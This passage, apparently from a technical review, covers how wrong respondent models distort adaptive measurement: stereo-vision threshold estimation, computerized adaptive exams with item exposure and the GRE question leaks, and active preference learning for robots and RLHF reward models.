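The models described so far all assume that a stronger stimulus is never harder to perceive. That is false for depth vision, because the two eyes' images no longer fuse when they differ too much. Some people reach this limit at a disparity as small as 480 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). As disparity increases, performance rises, peaks and falls back to chance. Similar curves occur in tests of pitch and of the visual field, and researchers often discard such data.

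Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, tested what happens when the model leaves out the fall. They compared ZEST, four versions of Psi and a non-adaptive method that used nine preset disparities. Each simulated observer had one of 13 thresholds between 5 and 1,960 arcseconds, and the researchers ran 2,000 sessions of 60, 90 or 120 trials for each combination of method and threshold. They counted any threshold above 1,300 arcseconds as stereoblindness and recorded it as 1,300.

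When the observers' curves only rose, the adaptive methods had median biases below 1%. When the curves rose and fell but the model allowed only a rise, the median bias exceeded 4,000% for every method, even with 120 trials. Many observers with good depth vision had estimated thresholds at or beyond the limit for stereoblindness. For example, recording a true threshold of 20 arcseconds as 1,300 is an error of 6,400%.

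In an adaptive session this error can reinforce itself. When the observer fails at a large disparity, the failure counts as evidence of poor depth vision under the model, so the procedure presents even larger disparities. But the non-adaptive method failed just as badly, so a model this wrong can ruin a test even when it isn't used to choose the stimuli.

Adding one parameter for how quickly performance falls brought the median bias below 5% for every method. The best two were psi-marginal and a new variant, psi-marg-grid, which repeatedly narrows or widens its range of candidate thresholds. With 120 trials, the middle half of their estimates spanned about 15.5% of the true threshold, the same precision as for observers whose curves only rise.

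The extra parameter has a drawback, because a curve that can fall almost anywhere can also fit random answers. The researchers simulated people who guessed on every trial and counted how often each method failed to classify them as stereoblind.

| Method, with a model that allows a fall | Random responders missed |
|---|---|
| Psi-marginal, psi-marg-grid and ZEST, 60 trials | about 4% |
| The same methods, 120 trials | about 0.15% |
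| Psi and psi-grid, 60 to 120 trials | 21–34% |
| Preset disparities, 60 to 120 trials | 56–63% |

All the methods missed about 1% or fewer with the model that allows only a rise. Chopin and colleagues recommend allowing for a fall even when nobody knows how common such curves are, provided there are enough trials. But their simulated observers followed the same formula as the richer model, and real curves may fall in other ways, so the recovery in accuracy is a best case.

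Psi-marginal beat ZEST in this study but generally lost to it in Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues' simulations, even in sessions of 100 to 500 trials. The slope that ZEST assumed may be one reason. Chopin and colleagues tried spreads of 1 and 2 and kept 2, which gave less bias. But their simulated observers' spreads were distributed evenly between 0.2 and 2, so ZEST assumed a curve as shallow as the shallowest of them. The 60th to 80th percentiles of that range would have been about 1.3 to 1.6. Whether a parameter is worth estimating depends on how much harm a fixed value does. A moderately wrong slope mostly makes the estimate less precise, and a short session has no trials to spare for learning the slope. Leaving out the fall makes the estimate useless, so the fall is worth estimating even in a short session.

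### Observers who change during the test

People learn, tire and lose interest during a session. In *Inference for psychometric functions in the presence of nonstationary behavior*, Fründ, Haenel and Wichmann (2011) simulated observers who change in these ways and analysed their answers as if one fixed curve applied throughout. The confidence intervals were too narrow, and more trials did not fix them.

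Suppose a person's threshold varies between blocks of trials with a standard deviation of 0.1 log units, and she does five blocks. Averaging over the blocks leaves an error of about 0.045 log units that adding trials to each block cannot remove. If the analysis ignores this variation and reports a standard error of 0.05, its 95% intervals contain her long-run average threshold about 86% of the time. With four times as many trials in each block, the reported standard error halves and coverage drops to about 66%. Adding blocks of the original length instead would make the estimate more precise, but coverage would stay at about 86%.

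Fründ and colleagues propose a simple way to widen the intervals that works almost regardless of the number of trials or the kind of change. Schütt and colleagues (2016) use a beta-binomial model, which lets the chance of a correct answer vary around the curve. Both remedies change the reported uncertainty but not the choice of stimuli.

Changes in the observer can also shift the estimates. *The slope of the psychometric function and non-stationarity of thresholds* (2013) notes that when the threshold drifts between sessions, a curve fitted to the pooled data comes out too shallow. If a researcher then uses that slope in QUEST, the error is at least safer than assuming too steep a slope. Drift within a session is harder to handle. Doll, Veltink and Buitenweg (2015), in *Observation of time-dependent psychophysical functions and accounting for threshold drifts*, model it as a threshold that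 moves over time, for example because people get used to a stimulus. A procedure like ZEST gives old and new answers the same weight, so if the threshold rises steadily, the estimate ends up roughly halfway between the starting and final thresholds. Adaptive sessions also often start with strong stimuli and end with weak ones, which can make drift hard to distinguish from the effect of the stimulus. Presenting preset stimuli in random order avoids this.

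Answers also depend on earlier trials. *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* reports that people in two-alternative tasks tend to favour whichever alternative was correct last time, a habit that weakens with practice but persists through several thousand trials. In simulations, this weakening accounted for 13% of the apparent improvement on such a task. Fründ, Wichmann and Macke (2014) reviewed a year of articles in two journals and found that only 1 of 54 relevant ones had tested and corrected for dependence between trials.

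Dependence between trials may have little effect on thresholds. *Signal detection in animal psychoacoustics* fitted a model to a ferret's responses to sounds and simulated 800 sessions with and without this dependence. The average threshold hardly differed, at 46.3 and 46.6 decibels, although strong dependence made the curves shallower. The simulations didn't use an adaptive procedure that seeks information, so they don't show whether such a procedure would magnify the effect.

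An adaptive procedure might even cause the change, because it shows people an unusual mix of stimuli, most of them hard to perceive. Bak and Pillow warn that observers may adapt to this mix, in which case the procedure would alter the curve it is meant to measure. The usual defence is that well-trained observers stay stable for the length of an experiment, but Bak and Pillow consider this an open empirical question.

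## What goes wrong in adaptive exams, and why are some questions overused?

Adaptive exams have two difficulties that vision laboratories mostly avoid. Their respondent model needs separate parameters for each of several hundred items, which developers have to estimate from earlier test-takers' answers. Developers also reuse the items for months on people who want high scores and can talk to one another.

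### An early mistake

The three-parameter model allows for lucky guesses but not for careless mistakes. Suppose a four-option item has difficulty 0, a guess rate of 0.25 and a high discrimination of 2, with *D* = 1.7. The table compares a lucky guess with a careless mistake, each of which makes the test-taker look more average than she is.

| Answer | Probability at her true ability | Probability at ability 0 | Shift in the odds towards ability 0 |
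|---|---|---|---|
| Careless mistake, true ability 2 | 0.0008 | 0.375 | × 450 |
| Lucky guess, true ability −2 | 0.251 | 0.625 | × 2.5 |

The able student needs about 13 correct answers at the same difficulty to undo her mistake. She may need more, because the exam now gives her easier items. A correct answer to an item of difficulty −1 shifts the odds back by a factor of only 1.02, since almost anyone of average ability would also solve it.

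*I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up* (Rulison and Loken, 2009) showed that early mistakes can make an adaptive test considerably underestimate able students, even when it has 45 items. Lucky guesses at the start bias the estimates for weak students much less. A typical sign of underestimation is an estimate that drops early and is still climbing when the test ends, which suggests that it would have risen further with more questions.

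Their remedy is a four-parameter model, which Barton and Lord had proposed in 1981:

$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-Da(\theta-b)}}$$

The new parameter *d* is the ceiling and plays the same role as the lapse term in a psychometric function. With *d* = 0.98, the able student's mistake shifts the odds by a factor of 18 instead of 450, and about six correct answers undo it. Rulison and Loken found that this model, combined with a less informative prior, reduced the bias and overall error for able students who started poorly. According to *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*, Barton and Lord had themselves taken a negative view of the model, and research on it stagnated for about 25 years.

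Lowering the ceiling *d* from 1 to 0.98 makes the test less precise for everyone else. With a guess rate of 0.25, it reduces the information from a well-aimed item by about 7%, so a 45-item test would need about three more items to reach the same precision.

On a paper test, the student could have caught her mistake by checking her answers. Howard Wainer of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs several large admissions exams, pointed out in *CATs* (2000) that adaptive exams usually do not allow this. If she changed an answer, the questions the computer had chosen based on it might no longer suit her.

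### Time limits and mixed abilities

Wainer also describes a scoring error caused by time limits. In 1997, so many people failed to finish one ETS adaptive exam that ETS began to score anyone who had completed at least 80% of the items. Researchers then found that people who finished would, on average, have scored higher if only their first 80% of items had been counted, so ETS dropped the rule and counted unanswered items as wrong. Standard item response models have no term for the time remaining.

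Adaptive exams also usually rely on the assumption that a single ability explains all the answers. *CAT-ASVAB Item Pool Development and Evaluation* describes how developers checked this for the adaptive version of the US military's enlistment test. Seven of the test's nine item pools measured more than one ability. In five of them, the easy items drew on everyday knowledge and the hard ones on school subjects. The developers kept a single ability score for each of these pools because adaptive selection would give each candidate the kind of item suited to her level.

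The general science pool needed different treatment because its items covered several sciences at similar levels of difficulty. One candidate could have received mostly biology questions and an equally able candidate mostly physics, and their scores could have been very different. The developers made the test draw on each science in fixed proportions. The respondent model was still wrong, but this restriction on the choice of questions limited the harm.

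### Items that look better than they are

Before using an item in an exam, developers calibrate it by giving it to a sample of people and estimating its parameters. An item's maximum information is proportional to the square of its discrimination, so a rule that maximizes information favours items whose discrimination the developers overestimated.

Suppose a pool has 200 items, all equally suited to the test-taker and all with a true discrimination of 1. Estimates of discrimination have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.15. If a test picks the 20 items with the highest estimates, those estimates average about 1.26. The exam therefore overstates the items' information by about 60%, although they are no better than the other 180. With a pool of 800 such items, the overstatement would be about 83%.

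The rule also favours items that the developers measured badly. If they calibrated half of the 200 items on a quarter as many people, the error for those items would be twice as large, at 0.30. About 86% of the items that appear to be in the top tenth would then come from that half. Van der Linden and Glas found this pattern in a 2000 simulation study. According to the summary in *The Capitalization on Chance Problem* (Olea, Barrada and colleagues, 2012), items with smaller calibration samples appeared more often at every level of ability, and items with below-average discrimination hardly appeared at all.

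The problem is milder in real pools, because some items really are better than others. Olea and colleagues simulated adaptive tests based on a Spanish test of written English, whose items have an average discrimination of 1.30 with a standard deviation of 0.31. For most levels of ability, the test's estimated information was about 30% too high when the items were calibrated on 500 people, and 12–24% too high with 1,000. Repeating the arithmetic above with their pool's spread and calibration errors gives similar figures, 33% and 20%. In a larger pool of 788 items, more than 90% of the items that the test selected for some people of middling ability had an overestimated discrimination. With randomly selected items the share was about half, as expected.

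For people of mid-range ability, the calibration sample hardly affected the actual errors in the ability estimates, but the reported precision was overstated. This matters most when an exam stops at a target standard error, because it then stops too soon. Researchers also often compare adaptive and fixed tests by their reported information, so some of the claimed efficiency of adaptive tests comes from overestimated items. Olea and colleagues conclude that adaptive tests are still more reliable than fixed tests of the same length.

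One remedy is to calibrate every item on two separate samples, then use one set of estimates to choose items and the other to score the answers. In the 200-item example, the top tenth of items by the first calibration would average 1.26 in that calibration but 1.00 in the second, because the two sets of errors are independent. In *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, van der Linden and Glas proposed a strategy based on cross-validation, which means checking a selection against data that did not influence it. However, splitting a sample makes the estimates from each half noisier.

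### Why a few items do most of the work

Even with perfect calibration, an exam that always selects the most informative item will overuse a few items. In a model without guessing and with *D* = 1, an item with discrimination *a* gives information *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). The maximum is 0.56 for an item with *a* = 1.5, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary item with *a* = 1. For anyone whose ability is within 1.28 logits of the more discriminating item's difficulty, that item gives more information than even an ordinary item whose difficulty exactly matches the person's ability. If abilities are normally distributed around the more discriminating item's difficulty with a standard deviation of one logit, that is 80% of test-takers. With a few such items spaced about 2.5 logits apart, the exam would not use any ordinary items until it had used them up.

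The start of the test also concentrates use on a few items. If every session begins with the same ability estimate and the computer always picks the best item, everyone gets the same first item, and there are at most two possible second items.

An item's exposure rate is the share of test-takers who receive it. Wainer reports that 15–20% of an item pool commonly supplies more than half of the items that test-takers see. For example, if a 30-item test draws on a pool of 300, the average exposure rate is 10%. If 50 of the items supply half of every test, each goes to 30% of test-takers on average, and each of the other 250 goes to 6%.

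The overuse of some questions undermined an early hope for adaptive testing. In 1983, the psychologist Bert Green expected large question pools to make memorization pointless. Wainer compares this to giving pupils a dictionary before a spelling test, since anyone who learned it all would deserve the score. But the selection rule mostly draws on a small part of the pool. In *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law* (2000), Wainer found that with the exposure controls then in use, a pool had to grow exponentially for its security to grow linearly. If doubling the pool adds one unit of security, adding three units takes eight times as many questions, and each question costs money to write and test.

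### Kaplan and the GRE

In 1994, ETS was introducing an adaptive version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many American graduate schools require. It offered the paper version four times a year with new questions each time, and the computer version almost every day from a stock of questions that changed more slowly. After clients told Kaplan, a test-preparation company, that lists of questions were circulating, it sent 20 employees to take the computer version once each and remember what they could. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), they reconstructed 70–80% of the questions. ETS suspended the computer test for the last week of December to introduce procedures that would show each question to a smaller proportion of students.

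ETS also sued Kaplan, which agreed in 1998 to pay $150,000 and not to copy questions again. Viadero (1998), in *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*, puts the number of test-takers at 22. She reports that the judge thought Kaplan had shown that some questions reappeared often enough to make cheating possible. ETS had corrected the problem by then.

The overlap between exams is better evidence that ETS was overusing its items than the 70–80% figure, because 20 people would have seen 88% of the pool between them even if each exam had drawn a random tenth of it. In *ETS and Test Cheating*, the advocacy group FairTest, a critic of standardized testing, quotes the president of ETS as expressing concern about how much the exams overlapped. She conceded that one or two good memorizers could have given a later test-taker a substantial advantage.

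In 1994 nobody showed that cheating had affected scores, but by 2002 there was evidence that it had. ETS found websites in China and Korea with answers to GRE questions that were still in use. According to CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters*, ETS compared score changes in 40 countries and found significant rises only in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea, where it then returned to paper tests. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) reports that average scores had risen by 100 points in China and 50 in Korea, on a scale from 200 to 800. A 100-point rise in the average could mean, for example, that half of test-takers gained 200 points each and the rest gained nothing.

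ETS later planned to drop the adaptive format and use each question only once, as Times Higher Education's *Cheats force rejig of US test* reported. ETS abandoned that plan in 2007 after spending four years and $12 million. The Harvard Crimson's *GRE Revisions Scrapped* attributes the decision to a shortage of seats and test centres, since everyone would have had to take the test on a few fixed dates.

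Leaks do not always have such large effects. In 2008, the Graduate Management Admission Council (GMAC), which owns the GMAT business-school exam, won a $2.3 million judgment against the operators of Scoretop, a website that posted GMAT questions. *Graduate Management Admission Council Completes Investigation of GMAT Test Takers* reports that GMAC cancelled 84 scores, 72 of them from people who had written on the site that they had seen its questions on their exam. But GMAC also concluded that the site's collections contained very few live questions and gave most users little or no benefit. GMAC has an interest in saying so, but it also had access to all the subscribers' exams. Its 2025 guidance lists harvesting questions as a serious violation, for which it can revoke scores and ban people from future tests.

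### From overuse to a wrong model

A leak changes how people answer an item. Chen, Lu and Moustaki (2019), in *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection*, represent it by adding a constant δ to the log-odds of a correct answer when the test-taker has seen the item in advance:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta - b + \delta)}}$$

They also expect such answers to be faster. If δ = 2, a person who had an even chance of solving the item now has an 88% chance. If people memorize the answer perfectly, they all get it right whatever their ability, so the item no longer measures ability. But the parameters in the exam's database stay the same, so the selection rule still rates the item as highly informative and keeps giving it to people, which exposes it further.

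The respondent model may therefore be correct when an exam opens and become wrong because of how the exam uses it. In the perception experiments, by contrast, most of the differences between the observer and the model existed before the session began.

Uneven exposure makes it easier to benefit from a leak. Suppose a test-taker knows the answers to all 30 items that a friend received from the 300-item pool. With equal exposure, she can expect to recognize 10% of her own test. If half of each test comes from the same 50 items, she can expect to recognize 18%, because the items her friend saw are likely to be popular ones that she also receives. The percentage will be higher still if the two have similar abilities.

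The effect on her score follows the same arithmetic as for the test-taker who guesses. Suppose she recognizes a share *k* of the items at every difficulty, the exam uses the one-parameter model, and she never guesses. In a long test, her estimate settles where she answers half the items correctly, which makes it too high by

$$\text{error} = \ln\frac{1}{1-2k}$$

| Share of items recognized | Error in estimated ability (logits) |
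|---|---|
| 10% | +0.22 |
| 18% | +0.45 |
| 25% | +0.69 |
| 40% | +1.61 |
| 50% or more | No limit |

In this example, uneven exposure makes the questions one friend remembers twice as useful to a test-taker. A test-taker who knew 70% of the questions in advance would keep getting harder ones until the pool ran out of them.

Leaks can also harm honest test-takers. Suppose a quarter of the people who get an item know its leaked answer, and the rest have an even chance of solving it. The success rate is then 62.5%, and if the developers recalibrate the item from these answers, it will look about half a logit easier than it is. Honest people who solve it will get less credit than they deserve. Recalibration can also make leaked items look more discriminating than they are, because people who bought a list of them tend to get all of them right, so success on one predicts success on the others.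 The selection rule may then rank these items even higher.

### Limiting how often an item appears

The best-known control is one that Sympson and Hetter presented to a military testing conference in 1985. It separates selecting an item from administering it. Each item has a probability *K* that the exam will actually administer it once the selection rule has picked it, so

$$\text{exposure rate} = P(\text{selected}) \times K$$

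If the rule selects an item for 80% of test-takers and the cap is 20%, *K* has to be 0.25, so the computer administers the item only a quarter of the times the rule selects it. Otherwise it sets the item aside for that person and considers the next most informative one. The rule then selects other items more often, so they may need limits too. The developers therefore simulate many test-takers, adjust every *K*, and repeat until no item exceeds the cap.

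A cap on how often an item can be used reduces precision only slightly in a pool with many good items, but much more in a pool with a few outstanding ones. Suppose the best item has a discrimination of 1.5 and the computer has to replace it three times out of four. If the replacement has a discrimination of 1.4, the average information for that place in the test falls by 10%. If the replacement has a discrimination of 1, it falls by 42%. Losses of this size across the whole test would make standard errors about 5% or 31% larger, respectively.

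A single exposure cap for the whole population can leave items overused within one ability group. If an item suits only the most able fifth of test-takers, its exposure rate can't be much above 20%, so a 20% cap has almost no effect on it. Everyone in that group may still receive it, and someone who wants a top score needs to learn only the items that group sees.

A cap also does little to reduce the effect of calibration errors, because the next-ranked questions tend to have overestimated discriminations too. In simulations by van der Linden and Glas, the Sympson–Hetter method only partly solved this problem.

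A newer approach makes the exposure limits part of the rules for assembling the test. Before each question, the computer assembles a complete "shadow test" that meets every requirement, including the exposure limits, and asks the best remaining question from it. *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests* reports that this gave perfect control of exposure rates on a pool from a law school admission test, with a negligible effect on bias and error.

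Another option is the progressive method, which starts with nearly random items and gives information more weight as the test goes on. Olea and colleagues found that it didn't make ability estimates less accurate, and that at most ability levels it cut the share of items with overestimated discriminations by 5–10%. Choosing items by difficulty alone almost eliminated the overstatement of precision, but greatly increased the actual error.

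### Saving the best items for last

Chang and Ying proposed *a*-stratified selection in 1999, reasoning that the computer needs a good estimate of the test-taker's ability to choose highly discriminating items well. As Barrada, Mazuela and Olea describe it in *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*, developers sort the pool by discrimination and divide it into layers, such as five layers of 50 items. A 30-item test then takes six items from each layer, starting with the least discriminating. Within a layer, the computer ignores discrimination and picks the item whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate.

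This also limits the damage from early mistakes. If the item in the first example had a discrimination of 0.5 instead of 2, the able student's careless mistake would have shifted the odds by a factor of only 3. Rulison and Loken found that the four-parameter model did slightly better than starting with less discriminating items. The layers help with calibration errors too, because the test has to use items with underestimated discriminations as well as overestimated ones. Olea and colleagues cite a 2002 dissertation by Willse that found almost no bias in the information reported for *a*-stratified tests.

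In many real pools the harder items are also more discriminating, so the early layers have too few hard items and the late ones too few easy items. A refinement called blocking groups items of similar difficulty and then distributes each group across the layers. Barrada and colleagues tested it on simulated pools of 250 items in which difficulty and discrimination correlated at 0.5. They also tried a version that accounts for each item's guess rate. Their measure of uneven exposure can be converted into the share of items that two random test-takers would have in common, which can't be lower than 12% for a test of this length.

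| Version of *a*-stratified selection | Typical error in ability | Items in common |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.302 | 19% |
| With blocking | 0.291 | 14% |
| With blocking and guess rates | 0.279 | 14% |

These improvements reduce both the error and the overlap, so security and precision don't always conflict. But the study did not include plain maximum-information selection, so it doesn't show how much precision is lost by stratifying. In a pool like theirs, if every item's difficulty matched the test-taker's ability, the 30 most discriminating items would give about 1.75 times as much information as 30 items drawn equally from each layer. As a rough upper estimate, then, the stratified test's standard error would be about a third larger. The real difference should be smaller, because few of the 30 best items will have the right difficulty for any one person, and a test that uses them first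 wastes some of them while its estimate of the person's ability is still poor.

Published results disagree about how much accuracy is lost. Barrada and colleagues say that Chang and Ying's original simulations maintained accuracy. *Computerized Adaptive Testing Using the Nearest-Neighbors Criterion* reports that both *a*-stratification and Sympson–Hetter-type controls made ability estimates less accurate. In *A Modified a-Stratified Method for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Gu, Ling and Qu (2019) attribute the loss to using too few of the best items late in the test. They recover some precision by taking more items from the upper layers, but this brings back some of the uneven item use that the layers were meant to prevent.

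### Re-estimating items from adaptive answers

Exams need up-to-date item parameters, and the cheapest source is the answers test-takers have already given. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Selection Bias in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, tested what happens when developers estimate the parameters from these answers. They simulated an adaptive test on two sets of real answers, one from Brazil's national secondary-school exam and one from an education platform, revealing only some of each person's answers. They then used the revealed answers to rank the items by estimated difficulty and compared this ranking with one based on a large, complete data set.

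| Answers used for calibration | Rank correlation, Brazilian exam | Rank correlation, education platform |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive only | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 40 people who answered every item | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The adaptive data contained over three times as many answers as the complete data from 40 people, yet gave a far worse ranking because the computer matches items to people. Suppose half of the test-takers have an ability of −1 and receive only items of difficulty −1, while the other half have an ability of 1 and receive only items of difficulty 1. Both groups solve half their items. The same results would be expected if everyone had the same ability and every item had the same difficulty. To distinguish these two cases, the developers need people who answered items of both difficulties, and an adaptive test produces few of them.

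Calibrating from adaptive answers alone is like the exam that discards its warm-up quiz, because it leaves out the original calibration that the computer used to choose the items. Kwon and colleagues found that adding the 40 complete records back removed most of the damage.

The rank correlation was only 0.09 on a live service that prepares students for the SAT, an American college admissions test. But the data came from 125 people who answered ten questions each, or about 24 answers per item, so much of the discrepancy may be noise.

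Their remedy keeps the original data and adds only those adaptive test-takers whose answers would change the existing parameters least. The correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.90. The remedy works if the original parameters are still right. But if an item has leaked, the answers that reveal the change are among those the filter is most likely to remove.

A more direct solution is to collect some answers to questions that the adaptive rule did not choose. *ROAR-CAT* describes a reading test for schools that gives each child 84 adaptive items and 16 new ones, drawn at random from a bank of 400, with one new item after every five adaptive ones. Each new item reaches 4% of the children, so collecting 1,000 answers per item takes 25,000 children. The new items make each child's test about a fifth longer.

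Van der Linden and Jiang (2020), in *A Shadow-Test Approach to Adaptive Item Calibration*, also hide trial items in live tests, but assign each one adaptively to the people whose answers should reveal the most about its parameters. Their method controls the exposure of trial items as well, because a new item can leak before it counts towards a score.

While items are still being calibrated, how much of a test should be adaptive depends on whether each item measures one ability or several. *A multidimensional Elo method for online item calibration* simulated tests of several abilities that updated people's and items' ratings after every answer, much as chess ratings change after every game. When each item measured only one ability, the estimates were most accurate when the computer chose half the items adaptively and half at random, and fully adaptive selection was much worse than fully random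 selection. When items measured several abilities at once, fully adaptive selection was the most accurate.

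## What does this mean for AI systems that learn human preferences by asking?

Robots and language models learn preferences much as an adaptive exam estimates ability, except that no answer is right or wrong. A robot shows its user two ways of doing a task, called trajectories, and asks which is better. A language model developer asks people to compare two answers to the same prompt. Both fit a reward function to the choices, usually with the choice formula introduced at the start. Each comparison takes someone's time, so researchers have looked for rules that pick the most informative ones.

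### How the system picks a comparison

A robot's reward function is often a weighted sum of features, and the weights are the unknown trait. For a robot that carries coffee, the features might include the cup's distance from a laptop and its height above the table. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes maximizing the expected information gain about the weights as the state of the art. In practice, the robot samples plausible sets of weights from its posterior and averages over them to estimate the gain from each pair of trajectories.

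Suppose half of the samples put all the weight on distance from the laptop and the other half put it all on staying low. If one trajectory stays farther from the laptop and the other stays lower, the first half might give the first trajectory a 95% chance of being chosen and the second half 5%. The robot's average prediction is then a near-tie, and the expected information gain is 0.71 bits. If one trajectory is better on both counts, all the samples predict 95% for it and the expected gain is zero. As the robot learns, its samples converge, and the pairs it predicts to be near-ties become near-ties for the person too.

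The same preference appears in language-model training. In the usual set-up, a network turns each prompt and answer into a list of several thousand numbers, φ, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the Fisher information from one comparison as

$$I = p\,(1-p)\;\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$$

where *p* is the probability that people choose the first answer and Δφ is the difference between the two lists. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at a tie and 0.045 when the rewards differ by 3, so a clear comparison gives less than a fifth as much information as a close one. Two nearly identical answers are no use either, because Δφ is close to zero. The ideal pair consists of two very different answers whose strengths and weaknesses balance.

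Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, favour near-ties explicitly. Their aim is to find out which answer is better in every pair, so they ask about the pair for which

$$\text{half-width of the confidence interval} \;-\; |\text{estimated reward gap}|$$

is largest. A pair with an estimated gap of 2 ± 1.5 scores −0.5, because the better answer is already clear. A pair with a gap of 0.1 ± 0.4 scores 0.3, so the rule asks about it first even though its interval is narrower. The saving can be large. Suppose there are 100 unrelated kinds of comparison, 99 with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Zhao and Jun's analysis implies about 200 answers for their rule, compared with 10,000 for a rule that always asks about the widest interval. The analysis assumes that people follow the choice formula exactly.

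### Near-ties and an irrelevant cue

Annotators, who are paid to compare answers, may respond to things that the reward model leaves out. Suppose an annotator gives a weight of 0.3 to an irrelevant cue that favours the first answer, such as neat formatting.

| Reward gap in favour of the first answer | Chance of choosing it without the cue | With the cue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.574 | 0.074 |
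| 1 | 0.731 | 0.786 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.964 | 0.012 |

The cue adds 0.3 to the log-odds in every comparison, which is a tenth of a gap of 3 but three times a gap of 0.1. It changes about one choice in 13 at a tie but only one in 84 when the gap is 3, so choices between nearly tied options reflect the cue most.

If the worse answer is the neater one and the true gap is only 0.1, the annotator chooses the worse answer 55% of the time. A rule like Zhao and Jun's keeps returning to such a pair because it is still unclear which answer is better. After about 400 comparisons of that pair, an ordinary 95% interval for the gap would lie entirely on the wrong side of zero. More comparisons by the same annotator would not correct this, because neatness would influence them in the same way.

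A cue that is unrelated to the features in the reward model may do little harm in a random sample of pairs, since it favors each feature about as often as it counts against it. Adaptive selection can change that balance. Suppose the cue is neatness, and the neater answer is also more formal in near-ties, while in comparisons with a gap of 3 the better answer is neater and less formal. If 14% of the comparisons are near-ties, the two effects cancel and the reward model correctly gives formality no weight. If an adaptive rule raises the share of near-ties to 50%, the reward model gives formality a weight of 0.21, even if it represents the rest of the annotator's preferences correctly.

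Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, derive the general formula. They study language models that judge answers in place of people, but the argument applies to any biased respondent. Let δ be the difference between the judge's choice probability and that of the people it stands in for. The average that matters is

$$b = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta \,\Delta\phi\big]$$

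taken over the comparisons actually asked. Checking the judge against people on a reference set does not guarantee that *b* is zero there, and even if it is, choosing different comparisons can make it non-zero.

One method is to add the judge's deviations to the respondent model as extra unknowns and choose comparisons that reveal people's preferences despite them. If a feature and a bias tend to vary together, with a correlation of ρ, and the judge's answers are the only data, the useful information about the feature falls to a fraction 1 − ρ² of its apparent value, or 19% at a correlation of 0.9. In a test covering 17 judges and 15 budgets, on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, this method reduced the average loss from acting on the learned reward by 29.1% compared with an otherwise identical design without the correction. The method still needs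 a description of how judges deviate, and Du, Zhang and colleagues show that errors in this description can make the corrected design worse than the uncorrected one.

Near-ties are among the most useful questions if the model has a term for the cue, because one answer gives 5.5 times as much information about the cue's weight as one answer to a comparison with a gap of 3. If the model lacks that term, near-ties are among the most misleading questions.

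### Moral preferences that shift or don't fit

In an earlier study, *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested several departures from the model at once, considering questions such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. They argue that active questioning relies on three assumptions that moral judgments may violate: preferences are stable, the model has the right form, and answers contain little noise.

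In a kidney-allocation study, participants answered 60 comparison questions a day for ten days, and many gave the patients' characteristics noticeably different weights from day to day. For some repeated questions, 10–18% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. Answers varied more on questions that participants found difficult, which are probably the near-ties that an adaptive rule tends to select.

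The tests used simulated people. Each weighed between 3 and 15 features and answered 5 to 50 comparisons. The researchers then fitted a linear model and checked how well it predicted 1,000 other choices, averaging over 50 simulated people per setting. They compared random questions with two active methods. The first always asks about the pair closest to a tie under the current model. The second is Bayesian and chooses the question that maximizes expected information gain.

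To simulate unstable preferences, they changed each person's weights once, after a set number of questions. Some people simplified their preferences to a single feature, some went from one feature to many, and some switched to entirely new weights. Both active methods beat random questions before the change. Afterwards, the result depended on the number of features, but in the opposite direction from the tests where people used simple if-then rules that the linear model couldn't represent.

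| Departure from the model | Few features | Many features |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences change during the session | With 5, the Bayesian method overtakes random questions again within about 10–20 questions if the change comes early | With 10, both active methods often do no better than random questions, or worse |
| Person follows if-then rules | Both active methods do about as well as random questions, or worse | The Bayesian method does slightly better after 30 questions |

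After a person's preferences change, an active method keeps using the old answers both to fit the model and to choose the next question. With more features, it has more to relearn from the few questions that remain.

Active questioning kept its advantage when the model was only slightly wrong. If a few features interacted, for example if dependants counted for more when the patient was young, both active methods still beat random questions after 30 comparisons. The advantage shrank as people used more features that the model did not contain. Noise mattered less when it followed the choice formula, with answers varying more on closer comparisons, and the Bayesian method remained more efficient than random questions. When the weights varied randomly from answer to answer, the Bayesian method beat random questions only if the variation was small.

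These results are milder than those from Sloman and colleagues' simulated gambles, where adaptive selection did clearly worse than random selection. Here, a badly wrong model usually made active questioning no better than asking at random, but not much worse.

### Options the person never considered

To use the choice formula, the system must also know what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when it doesn't. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never notices the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging. If people who see both packs choose the flashy one 88% of the time when they like such packaging and 12% of the time when they don't, one purchase raises the robot's estimate that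 she likes it from 50% to 88%. The estimate should have stayed at 50%, because she would have taken the only pack she saw whether or not she liked the packaging.

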